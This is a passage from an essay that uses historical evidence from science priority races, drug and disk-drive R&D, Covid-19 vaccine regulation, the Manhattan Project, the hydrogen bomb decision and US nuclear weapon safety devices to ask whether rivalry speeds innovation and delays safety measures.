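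Scientists could repair these structures because a poor one does little harm in the meantime, the archive's scores reveal its faults, and somebody wants a better version. A laboratory that lets a dangerous pathogen escape may not get a second chance. The expected cost of haste is the added chance of failure multiplied by the full loss. If haste adds one percentage point to the chance of failure, that cost is $1,200 for a structure that costs $120,000 to redo, and $1 billion for an accident that does $100 billion of harm.

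People might also be more careful if they knew that a failure couldn't be undone. A biologist who rushes a structure knows that someone can improve it later, so the size of the effect in this field may not carry over to more dangerous work. This extra caution would be weaker if outsiders bore most of the loss.

### What losers lose

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the effect of losing in 1,611 scientific races in which both teams had finished before either result became public. The losing team's papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner's, leaving them with 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. They were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal. Models of patent races, by contrast, usually assume that the winner takes everything.

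Scientists greatly overestimate how much they lose by being beaten to publication. In a survey, 822 structural biologists put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when the actual chance was about 3 per cent. They also expected losers to get 59 per cent fewer citations. Multiplying these two estimates gives an expected loss of about 16 per cent of a paper's citations, roughly 25 times the true figure of 0.6 per cent.

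The model in Hill and Stein's first study shows how these beliefs affect the quality of the work. A scientist in the model keeps working as long as the project is improving fast enough to justify the delay. Without a rival, the required rate of improvement is just the interest rate, *r*. If a rival is certain to be working on the same protein, it becomes

*r* + *L* / (*D*(2 − *L*))

where *L* is the share of the reward that a scientist loses by coming second. The rival is equally likely to have started at any time from *D* years earlier to *D* years later. The table uses an interest rate of 5 per cent and sets *D* to one year.

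| Reward lost by coming second | Improvement needed to continue |
|---|---|
| None | 5% a year |
| 21%, as measured | 17% a year |
| 59%, as scientists expect | 47% a year |
| Everything | 105% a year |

Projects improve more slowly the longer they go on, so researchers who require faster improvement to keep working stop earlier. Much of the haste in structural biology may therefore come from an exaggerated fear of losing, as American haste did when the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet missile force. Publishing the true odds would be an easy way to reduce it, but would not help where losing really is disastrous, as a state at war may expect it to be.

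Another remedy is to make second place worth more. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to reject a paper just because a rival published first. Structural biologists also once had an informal rule that ended many races early. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually left that protein alone, so the first team could take its time over the model. The rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer proteins remained unsolved, and today most teams keep their projects secret.

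### Drugs, disk drives and patents

The clearest evidence that companies might not spur each other on comes from the drug industry, which economists often treat as a typical case of racing. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used internal records from 10 large pharmaceutical companies, covering individual research programmes over more than 17 years. If the companies were racing, a rise in one company's spending on a type of drug should have led its rivals to spend more or to give up. Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between rivals' spending, and it disappeared when they allowed for scientific opportunities open to all the companies. Changes in rivals' spending were not correlated.

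A company's research tended to be more productive when its rivals got good results, whereas in a winner-take-all race a rival's success would leave less to discover. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as knowledge spreading between companies. Rivals may therefore have sped up each other's research without spending more in response to one another, although a single developer whose teams shared their results could have gained the same benefit.

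Cockburn and Henderson caution that their results don't rule out strategic behaviour, since theorists can explain almost any pattern of spending as the outcome of some race. They also studied only the search for promising drugs, and companies may compete differently in clinical trials, where they test whether a drug is safe.

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that computer disk drive makers behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after he allowed for technological opportunity, access to finance and firms entering and leaving the industry. This contradicts the models in which laggards give up. The pattern was weaker where many firms had entered or where companies made drives for their own computers. Firms in those situations have less reason to watch a particular rival, which makes it more plausible that the pattern came from firms responding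 to competitors.

We can't tell from Lerner's result how fast disk drives would have improved without competition. Laggards speed up an industry by trying harder, but this is at least partly offset if the leader relaxes. A firm that is behind also has to improve just to match what the leader already sells, and catching up doesn't advance the technology.

Two companies can apply to patent the same invention without knowing about each other, because the US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified close races by looking for cases in which an examiner rejected part of one application because another company had filed first. They found that 10 to 11 per cent of patents were in a race. Winners were 11 per cent more likely than losers to do related research afterwards,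 but winning a single race made no detectable difference to a company's total research spending. Large companies win and lose many races, and the results roughly cancel out.

A close finish can also mean that the rival made little difference to when the work was done. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876. If Bell had never worked on it, Gray would still have filed that day, unless their rivalry had made them hurry. The same reasoning applies to the 1,611 protein races, where the losing team had already finished, so removing the winner would usually have delayed publication by only a few months.

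### Covid-19 vaccines and the regulators

The Protein Data Bank scores the quality of the structures scientists submit but releases even the poor ones. A medicines regulator, by contrast, can keep a product off the market until its maker has tested it. Developers of Covid-19 vaccines raced in 2020 under very different regulators.

In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told developers that a Covid-19 vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective in a large trial. In October, after resistance from the White House, the FDA added that companies should follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the final dose before seeking emergency authorisation. This made authorisation practically impossible before the presidential election on 3 November, although President Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready by then.

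On 8 September 2020, the heads of nine competing companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to apply for approval of their COVID-19 vaccines only after a large trial showed they were safe and effective. They gave up little by pledging this in the United States, where the FDA would have refused an untested vaccine anyway. They also had a commercial reason to keep the pledge, because many people said they would refuse a vaccine that looked rushed. The pledge is therefore weak evidence that competitors will restrain themselves without a regulator, but good evidence that they may publicly support a rule that binds all of them.

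Development was still fast under the rule. The FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 11 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The trial had enrolled about 44,000 people and found the vaccine 95 per cent effective. Developers saved time by overlapping stages of testing and by manufacturing doses before they had results, often with public money. These methods risked money but did not require developers to skip the large trial.

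Time pressure still caused mistakes. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some participants in its vaccine trial a half dose, an error that Hill and Stein attribute to extreme haste. Scientists said the error made them less confident in the results, and correcting it would have meant starting again with new participants. British regulators authorised the vaccine on 30 December 2020. The FDA never authorised it, and AstraZeneca didn't report the results of a separate American trial until March 2021. Regulators can refuse or delay a product whose trial went wrong, but they can't recover the time lost to the mistake.

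Russia's health ministry registered a Covid-19 vaccine on 11 August 2020, before its large trial had begun. Developers at the state-run Gamaleya institute had tested it on 76 people. It was named Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. The developers announced early results from the large trial in November. In February 2021 they published an analysis of about 20,000 participants and estimated that the vaccine was 91.6 per cent effective.

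That good result does not mean the early registration was safe. If a vaccine seriously harmed one person in a thousand, a trial of 76 people would have a 7 per cent chance of including even one case, while a trial that vaccinated 20,000 would almost certainly include several. Russia also gained little time, partly because production was slow. Large-scale vaccination began in Moscow on 5 December, three days before it began in Britain and nine days before it began in the United States.

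The pandemic gave every government a reason to hurry, so this comparison can't show how much of Russia's haste came from wanting to be first. It does show the value of a regulator that can resist pressure from its own government. The FDA held back a vaccine that the president wanted before an election. In Russia, the same government developed the vaccine, registered it and promoted it abroad. A state that builds a weapon is in a similar position to Russia unless part of it is independent enough to refuse.

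## Whether rivalry brought nuclear weapons sooner

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, in secret during the Second World War, and no independent body had the power to restrain it. Many of its scientists believed they were racing Germany, but Germany had scaled down its own work before the American project reached an industrial scale. The case therefore helps to separate the effect of an actual rival from the effect of believing there is one.

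### From fission to the first test

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. Physicists in several countries soon saw that a chain reaction of fissions might make a bomb. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), two Hamburg chemists alerted the German War Office on 24 April 1939, and five days later a conference in Berlin recommended banning uranium exports. Refugees from the Nazis, such as Leo Szilard in the United States and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, feared a German bomb. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) identifies this fear as the original motive for both the American and the British work.

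| Date | The German threat | The American effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–40 | The German army starts a uranium programme, and refugee scientists warn of a bomb | A committee and a first grant of $6,000 |
| October 1941 | The German programme is running into difficulties, unknown to the Allies | President Roosevelt approves a major effort |
| December 1941 to June 1942 | The army gives up the programme, and Germany settles for a small reactor project | The US Army prepares to take charge and build factories |
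| November 1944 | Allied investigators find papers showing that Germany is far from a bomb | Work continues |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders | Work continues |
| 16 July 1945 | | First test, in New Mexico |

The first nuclear test came 79 months after the discovery of fission. For the first 34 of those months, until Roosevelt's approval, the United States did only small-scale research, although scientists had feared a German bomb almost from the start. Frisch and Peierls had meanwhile calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. Their figure was much too low, but it made a bomb look practical, and British scientists urged the Americans to pursue one. The United States was also preparing to enter the war, and *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) links this to the growth of American interest in 1941. Fear of a rival led scientists to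 warn of the danger, but the government paid for a large programme only when a bomb seemed feasible and war seemed close.

### What Germany decided

German officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time. On 5 December 1941, the army's research chief told the institutes working on uranium that their work was justified only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. Later that month, the army decided to cut its funding and hand the project back to a civilian council. The physicist Werner Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take Germany, and probably its enemies, many years to build, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016). His meeting with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942 only confirmed the project's low priority.

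Plokhy notes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that German physicists had worried about an American bomb. A feared rival and a war were therefore not enough to produce a crash programme. Popp and Reed (2026) found that the German scientists also never reached the crucial understanding of how a bomb works that Frisch and Peierls had set out. From the Manhattan Project's costs and staffing, they estimate that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started an aggressive programme by about mid-1940. The early fear of a German bomb was therefore reasonable, though it turned out to be wrong.

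The Allies had early evidence that the German nuclear programme might be small. By the summer of 1942, British intelligence knew that heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Germans needed for their reactor experiments, was going to only two addresses, one of them an academic institute. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that sharing this with the Americans might have prevented the atomic age. But the evidence was weak, since small deliveries to scientists could equally have been the start of a larger programme. Roosevelt had also approved the American effort months earlier. Preston (2017) explains that Allied intelligence came in fragments and that uncertainty about the German programme lasted until shortly before Germany's surrender.

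### Why the work went on

The physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that he had joined the project to deter Germany from using a bomb. Towards the end of 1944, he learned that the Germans had abandoned their own project long before, and he resigned. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once this became clear. The authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons.

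The project did not slow down in late 1944 or after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place ten weeks after the surrender. By then, fear of a German bomb was not the only thing sustaining it. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials already saw the bomb as an advantage over the Soviet Union. The government had also paid for most of the factories, so finishing the bomb cost little compared with starting it. The project's pace in 1945 is therefore weak evidence of how much fear of Germany had mattered in 1941.

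Germany's nuclear programme affected the American timetable mainly through what the Allies believed about it. If Germany had dropped its research in 1940 without the Allies knowing, the Manhattan Project would probably have gone ahead much as it did. Belief in a German threat drove the scientists who did the early calculations and lobbied their governments. Einstein, who had signed a letter warning Roosevelt, later said he would not have lifted a finger if he had known that Germany would fail.

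The war probably mattered most, because it is hard to imagine a peacetime government spending about $2 billion on a weapon that might not work. The effect of the fear of a German bomb is harder to judge, because American leaders at war might have wanted the weapon even without that fear. Together, the war and the fear almost certainly brought the bomb forward by years, but no one can reliably say how much of that was due to each.

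### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) recounts how physicists discussed the idea at Berkeley in July 1942, where Emil Konopinski suggested using tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Soviet Union had no comparable programme at the time, so technical opportunity explains the idea better than Soviet competition does. But work on the hydrogen bomb had low priority for the next seven years.

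The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test. Information from spies may have saved the Soviets about two years, according to estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists (1994). Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, but the test still shocked officials and Congress. Within weeks, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies were campaigning for an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

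The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, consulted its General Advisory Committee in October. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, chaired the committee. Its members supported making more atomic bombs and continuing research on fusion, but unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six members wanted to renounce it unconditionally, because they saw no limit to its power and thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviet Union attacked with hydrogen bombs, the United States could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to make American restraint conditional on a worldwide pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb.

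President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. According to one second-hand account, he asked his advisers, "Can the Russians do it?" and, when they nodded, said that the United States had no choice. Both countries went on to test hydrogen bombs.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | Mike, an experimental hydrogen device of 10 megatons, and King, a fission bomb of half a megaton | |
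| August 1953 | | The "layer cake", a partly thermonuclear bomb of 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | Bravo, a hydrogen device of 15 megatons, easily adapted for aircraft | |
| November 1955 | | A true hydrogen bomb of about 1.6 megatons |

### Whether the United States could have waited

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, argued that following the committee's advice would have been safe. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he considered what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. The Soviet layer cake test in August 1953 would have alarmed American leaders and led them to start an urgent programme. He thought American scientists, with better computers and more knowledge of fusion than in 1950, would then have tested something like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956.

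In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet test still takes place in November 1955. A gap of a few months either way would have made little difference, because it takes years to turn a test device into an arsenal and the United States had greater production capacity. The United States would also have had its fission bombs, including the one tested as King. York thought the Soviet test would more likely have come in 1957 or 1958, because without Mike, Soviet scientists would have lacked its evidence that a much better design existed.

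By York's dates, Truman's decision brought the first hydrogen explosion forward by about three years. This estimate assumes that, without the decision, the United States would have held back while the Soviet Union kept competing. Without a Soviet rival, the low-priority programme of the 1940s might have taken even longer.

The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, the layer cake, only nine months after Mike, but it was a different kind of weapon. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) points out that the gap between corresponding designs was three years. Lewis Strauss, the member of the Atomic Energy Commission who first proposed an urgent programme, believed that the decision had come just in time because the Soviet test followed so soon.

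A stronger reply comes from McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In The New York Review of Books (1982), he found York's case persuasive technically but not politically, because a president who had renounced the bomb and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered serious political damage. Bundy thought Truman made the right decision given the options his advisers presented, though they should have presented others. York had shown that waiting was militarily safe, but a leader's fear of looking weak can drive an arms race as effectively as military danger can.

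### How the Soviet Union responded

Soviet records unavailable to York and Bundy support the idea that American work set the pace of the Soviet program. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) that intelligence about American studies prompted the first Soviet inquiry in 1945. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed American design, and within three months the Soviet government ordered research into whether such a bomb was possible.

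By mid-1949 Soviet officials had recommendations for a larger hydrogen bomb programme, but they made no new decision until Truman announced that the United States would develop the weapon. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996) describes how a Soviet government committee met within four days of the announcement, and how the government ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb on 26 February 1950. A month after the American Mike test of 1952, the security chief Lavrenti Beria demanded every effort to finish the layer cake, an early Soviet hydrogen bomb design. Goncharov believes that the American Bravo test convinced Soviet scientists that a more effective design existed, which led them to discover it in March and April 1954.

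This sequence doesn't show that American restraint would have stopped the Soviet project. Soviet scientists had invented the layer cake by the end of 1948 and had begun looking for a better design before the American Mike test. In *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian Gennady Gorelik finds no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project noticed how much more powerful the American Bravo test was in 1954. He thinks Andrei Sakharov, the project's leading theorist, probably found the crucial principle independently. If so, York's worst case becomes more likely, though it still leaves the United States only months behind. Sakharov believed Soviet leaders would have taken an American halt for a trick or stupidity, according to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*. American restraint might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by removing clues and urgency, without persuading anyone in Moscow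 to hold back.

### Laboratories as a cause of weapons

Some scholars look for the causes of new weapons inside each country. In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista argued that American weapons usually began with scientists and officers who saw a technical possibility, built support for it and then used a foreign threat to win approval. Soviet weapons, he argued, more often began when leaders ordered them in response to a foreign development. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie traced the growing accuracy of nuclear missiles to alliances and conflicts among engineers, laboratories and armed services, and rejected the idea that it was simply a natural result of technical progress.

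The hydrogen bomb fits Evangelista's pattern. Teller had promoted it for years, but Truman had never heard of it before October 1949, according to Correll (2015). Teller's campaign succeeded only after the Soviet test. The bomb would probably have been delayed without either the laboratory's proposal or the political opportunity that the Soviet test created. Rivalry also strengthened the laboratories. York recalled in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the United States founded the Livermore laboratory, which he directed, after the Soviet test, the Korean War and the communist victory in China.

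The timing of a project can help show whether rivalry or laboratories drove it. If rivalry did, spending should rise after news of a foreign threat and fall when the threat proves false. If laboratories did, the proposal should exist before the threat, and its supporters should find a new reason for it once the old one disappears. By this test, the Soviet hydrogen bomb was mostly a response to a rival, while the American one had both causes. Before the first Soviet atomic test, American scientists had already planned one fusion experiment for 1951, and they added another in response to the test.

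Soviet design choices also provide evidence. In July 1950, designers considered a large fission bomb that could match the power of the planned layer cake. They kept the layer cake as the priority because it would teach them how to use fusion and could lead to bombs of almost unlimited power. A government that only wanted to match the size of American explosions could have chosen the fission bomb, so technical ambition influenced the Soviet programme too. The designers may also have been looking ahead to the next stage of the race.

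Missile accuracy is harder to classify. In the 1970s, American hawks warned that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) reports that, according to a Soviet official's archive, Soviet missiles had not reached that accuracy by 1991. In 1986 and 1990, the United States deployed missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Either a false belief about a rival or pressure from laboratories could explain these deployments. Records of the laboratories' plans before the warnings, and of whether lower estimates of Soviet accuracy ever reduced their budgets, would help decide between the two explanations.

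### Checking whether the atmosphere could burn

At the Berkeley discussions of 1942, Teller also asked whether a nuclear explosion could set off fusion in the air and engulf the world. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project. In an interview quoted by Nautilus, Hans Bethe, who became the project's chief theorist, recalled that he doubted the danger "from the first minute" and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

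The reasoning survives in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946), though it may differ in detail from the wartime version. Very hot nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but hot air also loses energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if it releases more energy than the air loses. The physicists made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at extreme temperatures, where losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature. The physicists still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

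Compton later said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Still, the scientists took the danger seriously and examined it well before the test, even during a war. Conditions for control work were unusually favourable, because the check needed only a few theorists and an error would have killed them along with everyone else. The answer was reassuring, so we can't tell from this episode whether the project would have accepted a long delay.

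Bravo's yield was more than twice what its designers had expected, partly because scientists had not adequately studied how one form of lithium in its fuel would behave. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Although they were behind the Americans, the Soviet designers halved the yield of their 1955 bomb to protect people nearby. Both countries had much more trouble with devices to prevent accidental and unauthorised explosions, which they had to fit to thousands of weapons.

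### The failure of international control

In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and inspect for violations. The United States would give up its own bombs only after these controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb in secret.

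Rivalry explains much of this deadlock, but the rivalry was about more than nuclear weapons. Stalin's government kept its whole society closed to foreigners and would probably have resisted inspectors in any case. American leaders distrusted Soviet intentions in Europe as well as in nuclear research. Comparison with a world without a rival is also complicated, because a single nuclear power would not have needed a treaty. Rivalry therefore created part of the control problem and also made it hard to solve.

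Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal avoided the dispute over inspectors. They thought that other countries could probably detect a hydrogen bomb test from outside, as the United States had detected the Soviet atomic test. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it. Bundy argued that Fermi and Rabi's idea could have become a ban on thermonuclear tests, which would have left theoretical research free. He did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and Sakharov dismissed the idea of such an agreement.

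No one put the proposal to the Soviet government, and Bundy found no evidence that anyone explained it to Truman. Bundy mainly blamed distrust of the Soviet Union, but also secrecy, narrow staff work and personal hostility between supporters and opponents of the bomb. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, urged the government to seek a ban before the first test, but the programme already had too much support to stop. In 1963, nearly eleven years after the Mike test, the two governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, with no inspectors on either side's territory. The treaty still allowed them to build hydrogen bombs and test them underground.

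## How long safety devices for nuclear weapons took

Engineers want a nuclear weapon to always explode when someone with the authority to use it gives the order, and never explode otherwise, a requirement they call "always/never". The two aims can conflict, because a lock that stops a thief will also stop a bomber crew that has not received the code. The American arsenal between 1945 and 1990 is a good test of whether an arms race slows work on control methods, and whether it keeps finished methods out of use.

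### From removable cores to sealed weapons

At first, engineers prevented accidental nuclear explosions by storing the fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction, in a capsule outside the weapon. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes how the crew inserted the capsule on the way to the target and removed it if the mission was called off. Without the capsule, a crash could set off only the bomb's chemical explosives. When aircraft began carrying bombs under their wings in 1952, the crew could no longer reach them, so a screw mechanism moved the capsule instead. From 1957 the United States built its weapons with the fissile material permanently sealed inside.

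Sealed weapons suited an air force that kept armed bombers on alert in case of a Soviet surprise attack. But they removed a simple and effective safeguard before engineers had anything as good to replace it, so the danger from accidents grew. Without a Soviet rival, the United States would have had much less reason to accept that danger, because it could have kept its weapons in two parts if it didn't need them ready at short notice.

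The main protection for sealed weapons was one-point safety. In these weapons, chemical explosives surround the nuclear core and have to go off at several points almost at once to squeeze it evenly. If a fragment or a fire sets them off at a single point, a one-point safe weapon blows apart with almost no nuclear explosion. The American limit was a nuclear yield equal to four pounds of TNT. The chemical explosion can still scatter plutonium, which is dangerous to inhale.

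### Three bomber crashes

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of about 4 megatons each. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. According to the National Security Archive (2022), only one switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. Charlie Burks, a former engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety systems, recalled about thirty other incidents in which a switch of this kind had moved by accident.

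In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The chemical explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs detonated on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium around the village. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. Two years later, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and the explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. None of these six bombs produced a nuclear explosion, so one-point safety worked in both crashes.

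After Thule, the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air on alert. No American nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since then, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a panel of physicists under Sidney Drell. Ending the flights required no new device. The Air Force had already cut them back after Palomares, apparently because they were expensive and missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. The arms race had led to the flights, but it also produced the missiles that made them less necessary.

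### What "one in a million" meant

In the mid-1960s, a typical requirement for a new warhead was that the chance of a premature nuclear explosion from a failed component should not exceed one in a million. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw that the figure had no unit. It could apply to each weapon, to each year or to the whole stockpile. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history by the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, gives the calculation that worried Walske. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the national risk could be

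10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

No politician could defend a 1 per cent chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. On 14 March 1968 Walske therefore issued two limits for new weapons:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. For 10,000 warheads, that comes to one in 100,000.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, the chance must not exceed one in a million each time a warhead is exposed to them.

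The total risk under the second limit depends on how often accidents happen. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear accidents, reports that more than 1,000 weapons were involved in accidents or lesser incidents between 1950 and 1968. If all of them had met the second limit and each had faced abnormal conditions once, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would have been about 0.1 per cent.

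The accident record could not show that the weapons were this safe. Even 1,000 severe accidents without a nuclear explosion would show only that the chance of one was probably below about 0.3 per cent per accident, which is 3,000 times the limit. Most of the recorded incidents were much milder. According to Schlosser, only 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire. None caused a nuclear explosion, but that result was compatible with a 10 per cent chance of one in each fire.

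Officials also found a weakness in how designers calculated one-point safety. If a detonation began at the most sensitive point on the explosive, the chance of a nuclear yield could be as high as one in 1,000. Designers multiplied this by a one in 1,000 chance that an accident would set off the explosive at exactly that point, to get one in a million. In April 1968 Walske required that the chance of a nuclear yield be no more than one in a million wherever the detonation began, which was 1,000 times stricter for the most sensitive point.

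Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop, and they did not require anyone to modify the thousands of weapons already in service.

### How the new devices worked

Engineers had assumed that a fire would make a weapon safe by melting the solder in its circuits. After 1968, a Sandia group led by Stan Spray burned and crushed components to find out. They discovered that charred material could start to conduct electricity and that melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken circuit. Nobody could predict what a damaged weapon would do, so Sandia looked for a design that would fail safely in any accident. By 1972 it had developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which rests on three principles:

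- Isolation means surrounding the parts that fire the weapon with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through strong links, which are switches built to stay open in an accident.
- Incompatibility means that a strong link closes only in response to a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. This is usually a sequence of 24 events, and a single mistake locks the switch.
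- Inoperability means that a part the weapon needs in order to explode, called a weak link, fails before the barrier or the strong links do. For example, a capacitor that stops working at a fairly low temperature disables the weapon early in a fire.

Each weapon has two strong links. One needs a coded input from the operator, and the other needs the motion of a real flight to the target. Tests suggested that fewer than one in 1,000 accidents would defeat a single strong link. If the two fail independently, the chance of an accident defeating both is below 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Engineers generally build the two links in different ways so that they will fail independently.

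Insensitive high explosives address the other danger, the scattering of plutonium. According to the House Armed Services Committee, conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while insensitive explosive requires at least 1,200. Insensitive explosive has about two thirds of the energy for the same weight, so warheads that use it are larger and heavier.

Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without authorisation. Sandia developed them in the early 1960s, mainly because the United States was stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries and wanted to be sure that an ally could not use them on its own. The weapons were there because of the rivalry with the Soviet Union, so in this case the arms race created the need for a control method, which engineers soon developed.

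### Research lag and adoption lag

The delay in making nuclear weapons safer has two parts. The research lag is the time it took to find a solution, and the adoption lag is the time it then took to install it in the weapons.

| Date | Research and standards | Weapons in service |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | | First atomic bombs |
| 1957 | | Sealed weapons replace removable capsules |
| 1958–68 | One-point safety limits vary from weapon to weapon | |
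| 1960–62 | Sandia develops coded locks | |
| 1968 | Walske sets common limits for new weapons | Armed bombers stop flying on alert |
| 1972 | Sandia develops enhanced detonation safety and, with Los Alamos, recommends insensitive explosives | |
| 1977 | | First bomb with enhanced detonation safety |
| 1979 | | First weapon with insensitive explosives |
| 1984 | | Work begins on modifying older weapons |
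| 1990 | | 52 per cent of weapons have enhanced detonation safety and 25 per cent have insensitive explosives, and the last missiles that worried Sandia leave alert |

Thirty-three years passed between the first sealed weapons in 1957 and the removal of these missiles in 1990. The research lag took up the first 15 years and the adoption lag the other 18. A presidential task group complained in 1985 that officials had known since 1973 how to make the stockpile safer but had begun modifying weapons only in 1984.

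The research could have finished earlier. A Sandia report from October 1961 recommended coded controls and isolating the detonators from sources of energy, according to the National Security Archive, but intensive work began only in 1968 and then took about four years. If Sandia had started in 1961 and worked at the same rate, it might have had the main solutions by about 1965.

One reason for the late start was that few people worked on safety. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, wrote "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", a paper pointing out that far more staff assessed whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers withdrew the paper and kept a single copy on file. Stevens thought Brumleve had overlooked Sandia's achievements, but credits him with starting a debate. In February 1968, a month after the Thule crash, Sandia held what Stevens believes was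 its first management review of nuclear safety, and it set up a safety department later that year.

This is some evidence that the arms race slowed work on control methods, since the staff were concentrating on the "always" half of the requirement. But a country without a rival would also want to know whether its weapons worked. Engineers also had little idea how many accidents there had been, and the existing safeguards had so far prevented a nuclear explosion.

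Some research remained after 1972. In the late 1980s, faster computers allowed designers to simulate an explosion in three dimensions for the first time. They found that some warheads were more likely to produce an accidental nuclear explosion than they had thought. The government quickly modified some of the Army's nuclear artillery shells, which shows that it could act fast on old weapons when it accepted that the danger was serious.

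### What the arms race contributed

The armed forces often opposed safety devices because they might delay a launch. When Sandia developed coded locks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years, according to Schlosser. Elliott reports that the command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid slowing a launch, and did not activate the locks until 1977. The Air Force has denied using such a code. In 1990, a submarine crew could still launch its missiles without a code from outside the submarine.

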